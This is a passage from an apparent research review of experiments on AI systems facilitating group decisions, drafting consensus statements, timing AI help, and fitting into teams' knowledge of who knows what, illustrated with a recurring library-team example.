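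Facts about Myloria, everyone's early favourite, were associated with larger changes in the decision than facts about Eldoron. One more point for Eldoron was associated with about 50% higher odds of choosing it over Myloria, and one more point for Myloria with about 50% lower odds. A group would therefore need almost two extra points for Eldoron to offset one extra point for Myloria. This is a correlation across groups, but it is what one would expect if people give more weight to facts about the option they already like.

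Participants rated GPT-4o better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for a human facilitator. In a ten-minute chat, seven messages of that length take up a lot of screen space and reading time.

### More agreement, and perhaps more accuracy

A later experiment got a much better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, José Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three strangers use text chat to choose a new professor from three candidates. Each candidate had ten ratings of "average", "good" or "exceptional". Everyone saw four of the ratings for each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others did not. Candidate A was the best, with four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each.

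The facilitator was GPT-5, which also saw only what people typed. When a new message arrived, the model scored how helpful three kinds of reply would be: a summary, a nudge to someone who had gone quiet, and a devil's advocate message, which argues for a different candidate when the group seems about to agree. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the model wrote that reply. In 46 groups everybody saw the same replies, in another 46 each member had a private facilitator, and the remaining 46 had no facilitator.

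A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A. Without the AI system, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6 percent). In each condition with the AI system, 26 of 46 succeeded (56.5 percent).

These figures combine two things, whether a group agreed and whether it was right. Córdova and colleagues also report that the odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as with none, and 4.75 times as high with a shared one. Together with the margins of error they give, these ratios fit only one set of whole numbers of groups:

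| Vote | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three for the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| **Share of unanimous groups that chose A** | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The main change is that far fewer groups split. Groups that agreed were right about two-thirds of the time, with or without AI. Unanimous mistakes also became slightly more common, though that increase could easily be chance. The change helps a team that can act only when everybody agrees, because split votes become mostly correct decisions. But a team that goes with the majority might gain much less. If many of the 23 split groups without AI had two votes for A and one against, a majority rule would have given them the right answer. The published results do not show how those votes divided.

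The transcripts also suggest that agreement contributed to the groups' success. The researchers checked whether the facts each member had seen by the end made A the clear winner. They did for all three members in 15 groups without AI, 12 with private facilitators and 19 with a shared one. Groups with private facilitators were therefore no better informed on this measure than groups without AI, but 11 more of them voted unanimously for A. Among the groups in which nobody had seen enough to make A the clear winner, 6 of the 11 with AI voted for A, compared with 1 of the 8 without. These numbers are small, but a complete set of facts cannot explain those six groups' success.

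The shared facilitator did bring out more information, with groups mentioning an average of 2.3 private ratings of A, against 1.7 without AI. Participants also liked it better, and some with private facilitators disliked that members got different messages. With private facilitators, ratings that everyone already knew were repeated about half as often, once the researchers adjusted for how much each group had discussed.

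The experiment cannot show which kind of reply helped, because every group with AI could get summaries, devil's advocate messages and nudges. Nearly everyone saw a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56 percent of people with private facilitators and 76 percent of those with a shared one, while nudges reached 22 and 59 percent respectively. Comparing groups that got a nudge with groups that did not would also be misleading, because the model chose when to send each kind of reply, and the groups that got a nudge were those with a silent member.

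### Why the two facilitators had different results

The difference between the GPT-4o and GPT-5 experiments is probably not due to chance alone. By a rough calculation, the city experiment is compatible with anything from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, and the professor experiment with a gain of 7 to 41. But the experiments differed in many ways besides the model.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
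|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Favourites before discussion | The same wrong city for everyone | A different candidate for each member |
| Rule for the best option | Left to the group | Most exceptional ratings |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| Pay | Flat | Bonus if all three chose the best candidate |
| Counted as correct | A majority reported the best city | All three voted for the best candidate |

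The last two rows probably explain a good part of the difference. In the city experiment, 254 of the 281 groups were already unanimous about their decision, so a facilitator that mainly helps people agree had almost nothing to improve. In the professor experiment, half the groups without AI split their votes and counted as failures. The bonus for unanimity cannot by itself explain the gain, because it applied to groups with and without AI. But it may have made people more willing to follow a summary that showed one candidate ahead, since holding out would cost everyone money.

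The stated rule may have made those summaries more useful. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and had to pass a check that they understood this. GPT-5's instructions for a summary included an example that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, so a good summary gave a running count of the ratings that determined the answer. GPT-4o's lists of pros and cons left the groups to decide whether friendly residents outweigh humid weather, and reasonable people can disagree about that. The library team is in the same position, because it has no stated rule for weighing parking spaces against a step-free entrance.

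But a rule is not enough, since the groups without AI had the same rule and only a third of them succeeded. The members' first preferences may matter as much. In the professor experiment, each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so every group included someone with reason to favour A and had to compare facts to settle the disagreement. In the city experiment, everyone's facts pointed to Myloria. The airline experiment supports this explanation, because teams that chose Gamma without a fully informed chatbot nearly always had a member who had preferred Gamma from the start.

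This makes the devil's advocate harder to credit. It should help most when everybody agrees too early on the wrong option. The city groups were likely to do that but had no devil's advocate, while the professor groups had one but started out divided. A devil's advocate that does not know the answer can also argue a group out of a correct choice. Even so, it is the most obvious addition to GPT-4o's role in the city task, and testing it there on its own would be informative.

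Group size is a weaker explanation. A group of five has more facts to get through in ten minutes than a group of three, and some members will stay silent. But GPT-4o largely solved the problem of silence, and many groups with GPT-4o still chose badly when they had enough facts.

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o, and it also waited for a suitable moment instead of posting every 90 seconds. Either difference could have helped. But the largest gain was with GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, when it had every fact about the pilots, so the information an AI system has may matter more than its capability. None of the three models is current, and newer ones may well write better summaries and interrupt less.

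### Statements that a group votes on

In those experiments, the AI system added messages to a chat, but an AI system can also write the text that a group adopts as its own position. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree.

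Groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system used these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election among the drafts. Members saw several of the resulting statements and ranked them themselves. They then wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used these to produce revised statements for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes. Some of the same researchers report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that the simulated election did the most to produce statements people endorsed.

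The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One participant in each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the members' opinions. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after criticism in this test.

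Members' opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side of the question rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change in other groups, whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. That comparison did not include ordinary conversation, so it does not show that the machine works better than a meeting. Groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the benefit comes from a good common statement, whether a person or an AI system writes it.

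The AI's statements gave minority views at least proportional weight. Where opinions differed, 29 percent of members on average were in the minority, and their views had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. But members' own opinions tended to move towards the majority. A team's minutes could therefore represent dissenting views generously even as dissent within the team shrinks.

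The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and the groups tended to move in the same direction on several questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. Since the same machine wrote for every group, a slant in its statements could produce this pattern. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when more of their statements leaned to one side, and found no clear link. But they measured only which side a statement took, so they could have missed any influence from what it emphasised.

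These questions have no right answers, so the experiments show that people endorse the statements but don't show that they decide better. The machine also can't check facts. If Ruth, Tomasz and Paul all wrongly believed that the annexe had a network connection, it could write a well-written statement saying so, and all three would vote for it.

Some critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe (2025) that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not want people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), also cited there, points out that choosing the training data, what to maximise and how to count votes builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues respond to the general objection by saying that people may endorse a statement as a fair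 account of a disagreement without sharing every view in it. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret, because the same vote can mean "I agree" or "this is a fair summary".

Other objections concern the people who take part. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen human relationships in a debate, but members of these groups never talked directly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study measured willingness without testing any AI-written statements, so people might change their minds after reading a few. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that members still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however quickly the AI drafts.

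*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* concludes from the criticism that participants should also be able to trace and contest how a statement represents what they said. The Habermas Machine lets them contest it in the round of criticism. Tracing is harder, because a statement meant to express common ground doesn't need to record who thought what. A team that filed such a statement as its minutes would need a separate note of who had objected and who had looked at the plans.

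## Does it matter when the AI's text arrives?

The AI systems in the last section's live discussions were available from start to finish, but at work people often bring one in at a particular stage. The library team could ask an AI system for possible sites in January, when every site is still under consideration, or an hour before the final vote. In one recent experiment, AI clearly helped teams at the earlier stage of their work but hardly helped them at the later one.

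### The same 15 minutes at two stages

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three students in China 40 minutes to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. The teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas (the search stage), 15 minutes choosing the best and developing them (the selection stage), and 10 minutes checking the text. Members could communicate with each other only by chat. Each had a private page for drafts and, at set times, a private panel for questioning the language model DeepSeek V3.2.

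The researchers randomly assigned the teams to five schedules. Four raters with industry experience scored every proposal, mainly for originality, without knowing which team had written it. A team's score is the average of its proposals' scores, on a scale of roughly 1 to 7.

| When the AI was available | Questions per team | Ideas written down by the end of search | Proposals submitted | Score |
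|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search stage | 14.9 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| Search stage, with a warning | 12.5 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 4.71 |
| All stages | 30.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.87 |
| Selection stage | 13.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Never | – | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |

Moving 15 minutes of AI access from search to selection lowered the score by 0.36 points, or 0.62 standard deviations. Teams that had the AI only during selection did not score detectably higher than teams without it. Teams that had it throughout did as well as those that had it only during search, so adding access during selection did no visible harm. The warning under every reply told teams to treat AI output as a starting point. It cut the share of submitted sentences that closely matched the AI's text from 65 to 47 percent, with no detectable change in the score.

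The margin of error on the 0.36 points is wide, from 0.06 to 0.65, and the result is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for making eight comparisons. The raters agreed only modestly with one another, though the gap remained whichever rater the researchers left out. The early and late teams used the same model, but with different instructions. Its instructions were to supply as many ideas as possible during search, and to refine and screen them during selection.

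Comparing the late teams with those that had the AI throughout avoids this problem, because both had the same assistant during selection. The late teams used 29 percent of their questions at that stage to ask for new ideas, and the others used 11 percent. Some of the late teams were probably just trying out an unfamiliar tool, but the gap remained (21 against 9 percent) when the researchers excluded each team's first three questions. Teams that began selection with few ideas evidently kept looking for more during that stage.

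### Why late ideas get in unexamined

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. When the search stage ends, the team compares its ideas and keeps the best few, so an AI idea that arrives before then has to compete for a place. A later idea is already neatly written out, and comparing it with the others would take time the team needs to finish its proposals. These teams also knew that quantity would count a little towards their score. The easiest course is then to add the new idea without comparing it. In the researchers' numerical example, a team compares a new idea only if about half of the selection stage remains.

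Suppose a team has *n* ideas of its own, the AI can supply *a* more, and the team keeps the best *k*. *M*(*n*) is the average quality to expect from the best *k* of *n* ideas, and *μ* is the average quality of all ideas. A team with late access keeps its own best *k* and adds *r* AI ideas unexamined. *B* is the time for developing proposals, *β* is the development work the AI takes over, and *h* gives the quality that a proposal gains from its share of that effort. The advantage of early access then has three parts:

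| Part | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More ideas to choose from | *M*(*n* + *a*) − *M*(*n*) | 5.12 − 4.87 = 0.25 |
| No unexamined ideas to lower the average | *r*/(*k* + *r*) × (*M*(*n*) − *μ*) | 6/8 × (4.87 − 4.30) = 0.43 |
| More development for each proposal | *h*(*B*/*k*) − *h*((*B* + *β*)/(*k* + *r*)) | 0.566 − 0.283 = 0.28 |

In the example, the team has six ideas and the AI supplies six equally good ones. Quality averages 4.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With early access, the team picks the best two of all twelve, which average 5.12. With late access, it picks the best two of its own six, which average 4.87, and submits them with all six of the AI's. It must also spread its development time over eight proposals instead of two, with no help from the AI. (*B* is 1, *β* is 0 and *h*(*e*) is 0.8√*e*.) The total advantage of early access is 0.96 points.

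The real gap was little more than a third of that. The late teams mostly replaced their earlier ideas instead of adding to them, which is not quite what the formula assumes. Only 5 percent of the text they submitted matched anything they had before selection began, compared with 22 percent for teams without AI. Under the model, discarding their own best ideas should have hurt their results, but they scored no lower than teams without AI, and their proposals were no less developed.

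The first part of the formula has the best support. Huang and colleagues calculate from the variation in ratings that choosing two ideas from 20 instead of from 4 should add 0.46 points. Teams with early access actually scored 0.49 points higher than teams without AI. But the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that teams always recognise their best ideas.

How much late access hurts a team also depends on what the team wants from its proposals. If only each team's best proposal counts, the late teams scored 0.43 points higher than the teams without AI and 0.22 points lower than the early teams, though chance could just about explain the second gap. A team that needs a single good idea, and can recognise it, may therefore still gain from asking the AI late.

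### Text that only one member has seen

Other members saw the AI's replies only if the member who asked for them posted them in the chat. Huang and colleagues divided the replies into 8,603 pieces and traced each one into the chat and the final submission.

| Share of the AI's output that | AI during search only | AI during selection only |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in the team chat | 27.7% | 26.3% |
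| Entered the submission | 14.6% | 23.7% |
| Entered it nearly word for word | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| Entered it without appearing in the chat | 3.9% | 9.6% |

Late teams posted about the same share of the AI's output in the chat, but they put more of it into their submissions without discussion, partly because people asked for finished text more often during selection. When the researchers compared similar requests, the differences in the second and third rows halved and could be due to chance. The share of text that bypassed the chat was still 3.3 percentage points higher in the late teams.

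In teams that had the AI throughout, 29 percent of the output they got during the final check also went into the submission without appearing in the chat. These teams still scored as well as any, and Huang and colleagues found no link between a submission's score and its share of AI text, discussed or not. Undiscussed text therefore doesn't seem to make submissions worse.

AI text added late could do more harm in a team record, because people later read the record as an account of what the group knew or agreed. Suppose Ruth privately asks an AI system to polish the minutes just before she files them, and it adds "so it can take the new computers". Tomasz and Paul would first see those words in April, in a document that appears to report their meeting. An assistant that replies in a shared channel, as Claude Tag does, at least gives them a chance to object.

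If a team brings in AI too late, asking another AI system to review the work may not reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues had ten language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, score the proposals by the same criteria as the human raters. The models' scores also showed a benefit from having AI, but no advantage from having it early. The models scored the early teams 0.08 standard deviations below the late ones, while the human raters scored them 0.59 above on the same scale. The human raters also took off 0.18 points for each extra proposal in a submission, compared with 0.06 for the models, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement. Most of it arose because the human raters scored the late proposals themselves lower and the models did not. The human raters could be wrong, but they had expertise relevant to the task.

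### Thinking first and reading second

These results favour bringing AI in early, but other research favours letting people think for themselves first. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments for a health claim, for example that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas of their own first.

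People who started with GPT-4 produced ideas that overlapped more with the AI's (0.90 against 0.65 on a measure of shared wording). This difference is partly built into the design, since nobody can copy text they have not yet seen. Those who started with GPT-4 also felt less authorship of the result (3.97 against 4.99 on a seven-point scale). They listed fewer ideas on average (3.9 against 5.6), but that difference could be chance, although the study's abstract presents it as a finding. Nobody rated the quality of the ideas.

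In *From Planning To Revision*, a study of 253 people writing short essays, AI help with planning reduced the writers' sense of authorship only slightly, even though planning comes first. Help with drafting reduced it most. What the AI writes for someone may therefore matter as much as when the text arrives.

Psychologists have studied the order of advice and judgement at least since Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). Having an opinion first can make people worse at using good advice. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had students estimate the calories in 20 foods. Some gave an estimate, saw five other people's and then gave a final answer. They kept their first answer 52.5 percent of the time, and their average error fell from 91 calories to 76. Others saw six people's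 estimates without being told which food they were for, so they could not form their own view, and their average error was 66 calories.

In a second study, nobody had to give a first estimate, and students who knew the food were again wrong by 76 calories on average. People seem to neglect advice because they have an opinion, whether or not they write it down. If so, asking colleagues to write down their views before they read a recap probably does little harm, because most would have a view anyway. The students' advice also came from several independent people, whose errors partly cancel out. A single AI text lacks that advantage, and ignoring it is sometimes wise.

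Experiments have found problems both when people see AI advice at the start and when they see it after making their own judgement. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants looked for signs of disease in animal X-rays. Those who saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray were at greater risk of anchoring on them. Those who made a provisional diagnosis first rarely changed it, even when it differed from the AI's findings. Most studies of reliance on AI have people answer before they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, counted only four studies, about 18 percent, that showed people the advice and the task together. Most of the research is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone opens a recap without first forming a view.

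When the AI is good, people can be more accurate if they read its text before giving their own answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors work through written cases with a system built on GPT-4. Doctors who read the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who read it after giving their own scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent without AI. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who read the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. With a weaker AI, reading its analysis first could lower their scores.

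Doctors who answered first also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first, and 3 percent when the AI did. If Ruth tells an AI system that she prefers the bank and then asks it to summarise the options, the summary may be a better-written version of her own view.

### Groups that take a position first

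No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of groups whose members committed to a view before reading an AI summary with those of groups that read the summary first. The closest evidence is about how people prepare for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people rate a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, before discussing it in groups of three. Between the rating and the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

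Discussions among people who had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than the video group's, and 0.27 higher than the writing group's, so writing alone added almost nothing on average. The score covers qualities such as how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments, because there is no correct answer on these policies to check against. The same AI model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. The researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, but human scores for all the discussions would be more convincing, since Huang's AI judges differed from the human ones.

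*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) describes pairs of people who could talk alone before bringing an AI agent into their discussion, and who used that time to bring out their own ideas. The agent then tended to affirm whichever opinion was already dominant, which could leave an undecided person feeling outnumbered. The researchers suggest that people may benefit from having a firmer position before the agent joins, but say they cannot be sure.

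In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), participants chose an answer alone, read a debate, and answered again before a group discussion or a vote. They corrected their judgements, but everyone had answered before reading, so the experiment cannot show whether that order helped.

### Choosing among ideas and weighing facts

The two sets of findings are compatible, as Huang and colleagues point out, because both of Qin's groups got the AI's ideas before they had to choose among any. People could think alone first, then add the AI's ideas, then compare everything and choose. Early access reduced the teams' own thinking in Huang's experiment, where the number of their own ideas in their notes fell from 3.9 to 1.3. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), a small study of 24 people, also found that groups with AI came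 up with fewer ideas of their own, with no clear change in quality. A few minutes alone at the start might prevent this, but nobody seems to have tested the full sequence in teams. Huang's selection stage always began after 15 minutes, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the stage from the effect of elapsed time.

It is less clear how far this applies to a decision with a right answer. A product team can collect 20 ideas, discard 17 and lose very little, which is why a larger pool helps. Once the library team has narrowed its choice to two buildings, an AI system mostly contributes facts, and the team has to weigh all the relevant ones instead of keeping only the best few. A false statement about the network can do damage whenever it arrives, but if it arrives early, Ines has time to check the plans. People may accept late facts as readily as Huang's teams accepted late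 ideas, but the experiment did not test that.

Forming a view before reading the recap protects Paul if the recap is wrong about something he knows. But when there is a right answer, as in a hidden profile, people who have already chosen find it harder to use the facts that would correct their choice, as happened with the students who chose a professor from one partial list. Members could write down the facts they know before reading the recap, without saying which building they prefer, though none of these experiments tried that.

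## How does a team keep track of who knows what when one member is an AI?

If Ruth wants to know about the annexe's network in April, she can wait for Ines to return from holiday or ask the AI system that wrote the recap. Her choice depends on the team's directory, meaning its members' knowledge of who knows what. The directory used to cover four colleagues, and now it also has to cover the AI system, which can produce an answer on almost any subject but has no first-hand knowledge of the annexe.

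Researchers measure specialization, credibility and coordination in a transactive memory system. An AI system can contribute to all three, though seldom in the way a colleague would.

### What each side knows about the other

Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly use generative AI at work, 11 of them daily or almost daily. The interviewees had learned what the AI was good for, such as editing text, writing code and looking things up. The AI could take account of what they said about their jobs, but only within one conversation. One interviewee said, "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again". Meske and colleagues call this temporary memory and conclude that generative AI has no lasting directory of who knows what.

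Some products no longer start afresh each session. Claude Tag, for example, keeps its notes between sessions, so a note that Ines looks after the computers would still be there in April. Meske and colleagues do not say when they held the interviews, but the constant restarting that people complained about is specific to certain products, and developers can change it.

A saved note about Ines's job is only part of a directory. Someone has to tell Claude about her job, or Claude has to choose to save that fact, and the note becomes wrong if she changes jobs. Claude also has to use the note by sending Ruth to Ines instead of answering from the recap. Persistent memory makes this referral possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Claude may well just answer, since people use it to get answers. The library team could test this in a minute by asking Claude who would know whether the annexe has a network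 connection.

An AI system that made good referrals might keep a better directory than the members do. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* argues that AI memory systems could map who has what expertise, which would help teams whose members rarely meet. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* suggests that AI could also help a team reassign responsibilities when somebody joins or leaves, but warns that people might rely on this help so much that they stop building their own memories. A new colleague who gets every referral from Claude may never learn that the network is Ines's area, and so won't know whom to ask when the note is missing.

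### Trust, and how to measure it

The people Meske and colleagues interviewed credited AI with expertise but still checked its work. How much they checked depended on the task. They were mostly happy to let it polish text when they had already settled the content, but they didn't trust it for facts that were new to them. They saw less need to check the work of human colleagues, especially senior ones. Meske and colleagues therefore propose that people's directories now include "trust markers". An entry for the AI might read "knows a lot about this, but verify".

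This rule works badly for recaps. Because the team supplied the content, a recap looks like text the AI has merely polished, and readers will probably treat it as the kind of AI output they can trust. But Ines's "probably" disappeared in this kind of rewriting. Paul might check an AI system's advice on cabling but never think to check its account of what a colleague said.

*Cultural Variations in Human-AI Partnership* describes a questionnaire that Mahir Akgun and Sacip Toker developed about working with generative AI as a transactive memory partner. Three of its six parts cover teamwork with the AI (specialization, coordination and credibility). The other three cover people's views of their own thinking, their views of their own memory, and how much mental work they hand over to AI. Akgun and Toker tried the questionnaire on 437 people in Türkiye and 476 in the United States. The answers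 about people's own abilities and about handing over work grouped in much the same way in both countries, but the answers about teamwork did not. Coordination scores from the two countries may therefore measure somewhat different things. Akgun and Toker call this a first phase and say the questionnaire needs further tests before it becomes a validated scale.

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) surveyed 891 students. Confidence in the partnership with AI did not directly predict critical thinking. Students with more practical experience with AI were more likely to divide work with the tool and rework what it produced, and both habits were associated with critical thinking. Experience was linked to critical thinking only through these habits. The survey can't show that either habit improves thinking, because students answered everything in one sitting and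 the only measure of critical thinking was a yes-or-no question about whether they had ever engaged in it during the task.

A questionnaire like this measures what one person believes about working with an AI system, which can be wrong. Ruth could give the AI the highest credibility rating even if its answer that day described a network that doesn't exist. In a human team, researchers can also question every member and check whether Ruth's view of Ines matches Ines's view of herself. An AI system has no comparable view of its own expertise, and its answers to the questionnaire would not show how it handles a real question.

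Researchers also cannot add up the scores of Ruth, Tomasz, Ines and Paul to find out whether the team agrees on what to ask the AI. It would be better to ask each member separately whom or what they would consult about the network, the lease and the entrance, then compare the answers with who actually knows about each.

The credibility part of the questionnaire seems to detect changes in how people work. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) adapted a transactive memory questionnaire for 42 students on a data visualisation course. All the students used a small, error-prone model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on their own computers. They were randomly assigned to work out an approach before consulting the model, to evaluate its output against course materials, or to use it freely. At the end of the course, the average credibility scores,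 adjusted for students' starting scores, were 5.65, 6.22 and 6.60 respectively. Only the difference between the think-first and free-use groups was statistically significant. Scores for specialization and coordination did not differ detectably between groups.

Thinking first therefore made students more sceptical of an unreliable model. Islam and colleagues measured students' opinions, not how many errors they caught, so nobody knows whether the students became better at telling the model's good answers from its bad ones. The same routine could make people too sceptical of a more reliable model.

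### Who asks, and who answers

Coordination was the most one-sided of the three in the interviews. People gave orders and the AI carried them out, which one interviewee compared to a boss and an employee. A human colleague might come to Ruth with a worry about the lease, but the AI waited for her to ask. This too depends on the product. Claude Tag can now join a channel's conversation unprompted, though an assistant that speaks up more often is useful only if it has something the team lacks.

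In *Human-AI teaming*, an early study of whole teams, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses as they treated a simulated patient in 45 teams of four. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. It produced measurements and curves, not text, and everyone had worked with it for at least six months. Each time someone looked for information from the ventilator or a colleague, the study noted whether the next behaviour the researchers recorded was a new idea about the diagnosis.

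In the 22 teams that treated the patient best, new ideas came straight after a look at the ventilator's data more often than chance would explain. In the other 23 teams, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. In both sets of teams, new ideas came straight after a question to a colleague less often than expected. Speaking up, which here meant voicing a doubt or contradicting someone, followed a similar pattern.

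This does not mean that doctors should stop talking to each other. Bienefeld and colleagues counted only the very next action, so if a nurse asks three colleagues in a row and then suggests a diagnosis, the first two questions look useless. They also observed the teams without assigning anyone to use the ventilator more or less, and by a rough calculation, the difference between the better and weaker teams could be due to chance. The study is most useful as an example of a machine with a clear place in a team's directory. Everyone knew what information they could get from the ventilator, and they could not get it from anyone else in the room. The information people can get from a general-purpose chatbot is not so clearly limited.

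A team can decide which of its members use the AI. *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which 60 pairs of students in China each wrote two press releases. Nobody had AI for the first, about an electric bicycle. For the second, about augmented-reality glasses, the researchers gave the chatbot Kimi to one member in 40 pairs and to both members in the other 20. Marketing professionals rated the press releases without knowing who had used AI.

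| | No AI (first task) | One member had AI | Both had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 7 | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Minutes taken | 30.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Difference between what the two members said (0 = none) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The first column is a poor comparison because the task without AI always came first, so the pairs had practised by the time they got the chatbot. The other two columns are more informative because the researchers assigned the pairs at random. Pairs with a single AI user were faster and wrote better press releases. They also disagreed more, and one member asked a larger share of the questions.

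The researchers' explanation is that the person without AI had to ask questions, and that the pair combined two sources of ideas instead of using the same one twice. This is plausible, but their measure shows only that one member asked more, not which one. The last row of the table, which they call cognitive diversity, compares the wording of the two members' speech. If one student reads out the chatbot's suggestions while the other comments on them, their words will differ even if they understand the product in the same way.

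A simpler explanation is that having one AI user settles who does what. Both students know where the AI's text will come from, and the user has to say it aloud before the pair can discuss it. In the product-design experiment by Huang and colleagues, however, some of the AI's text reached the final document without appearing in the team's chat. But a press release takes only minutes to write, and if Tomasz were the library's only AI user for a year, the others would depend on what he thought to ask.

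### Is a colleague still worth asking?

In the largest experiment on this question, described in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial specialist and one research and development (R&D) specialist. Roughly half of each group could use a tool built on GPT-4. Experts rated each proposal without knowing who had used the tool.

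| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| A pair | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Among people who worked alone without AI, R&D specialists proposed technical solutions and commercial specialists proposed commercial ones. With AI, the two professions' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs with AI also submitted more balanced proposals than pairs without it, which tended to submit either clearly technical or clearly commercial ones, perhaps because one partner dominated.

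These results weaken one reason to consult colleagues. If Tomasz wants to know what a building manager would usually worry about in a school annexe, an AI system can give him a decent list without his having to wait until Paul is free. The researchers estimate, very roughly, that 60 percent of the benefit to people working alone came from the AI doing what a teammate would otherwise have done. They base this on AI helping pairs less than individuals, which would also happen if good proposals are harder to improve.

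Other reasons still apply. The task called for ideas that any well-informed professional might have, and GPT-4 had plenty of general knowledge about products and marketing. But nobody can work out from general knowledge whether the annexe has a network connection. Similarly, in the airline experiment by Zercher and colleagues, the chatbot clearly helped only when it had every fact about the pilots. So the AI can replace Paul as a source of general advice on buildings, but not as a source of what he noticed when he walked through this one, such as the step-free entrance.

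Colleagues may also be better at judging ideas. Each person or pair at Procter & Gamble came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, against about 37 percent for those with AI. The AI users still developed better ideas because all five of their ideas were better. Pairs with AI produced the highest share of top-rated proposals, although chance could just barely explain their lead over individuals with AI.

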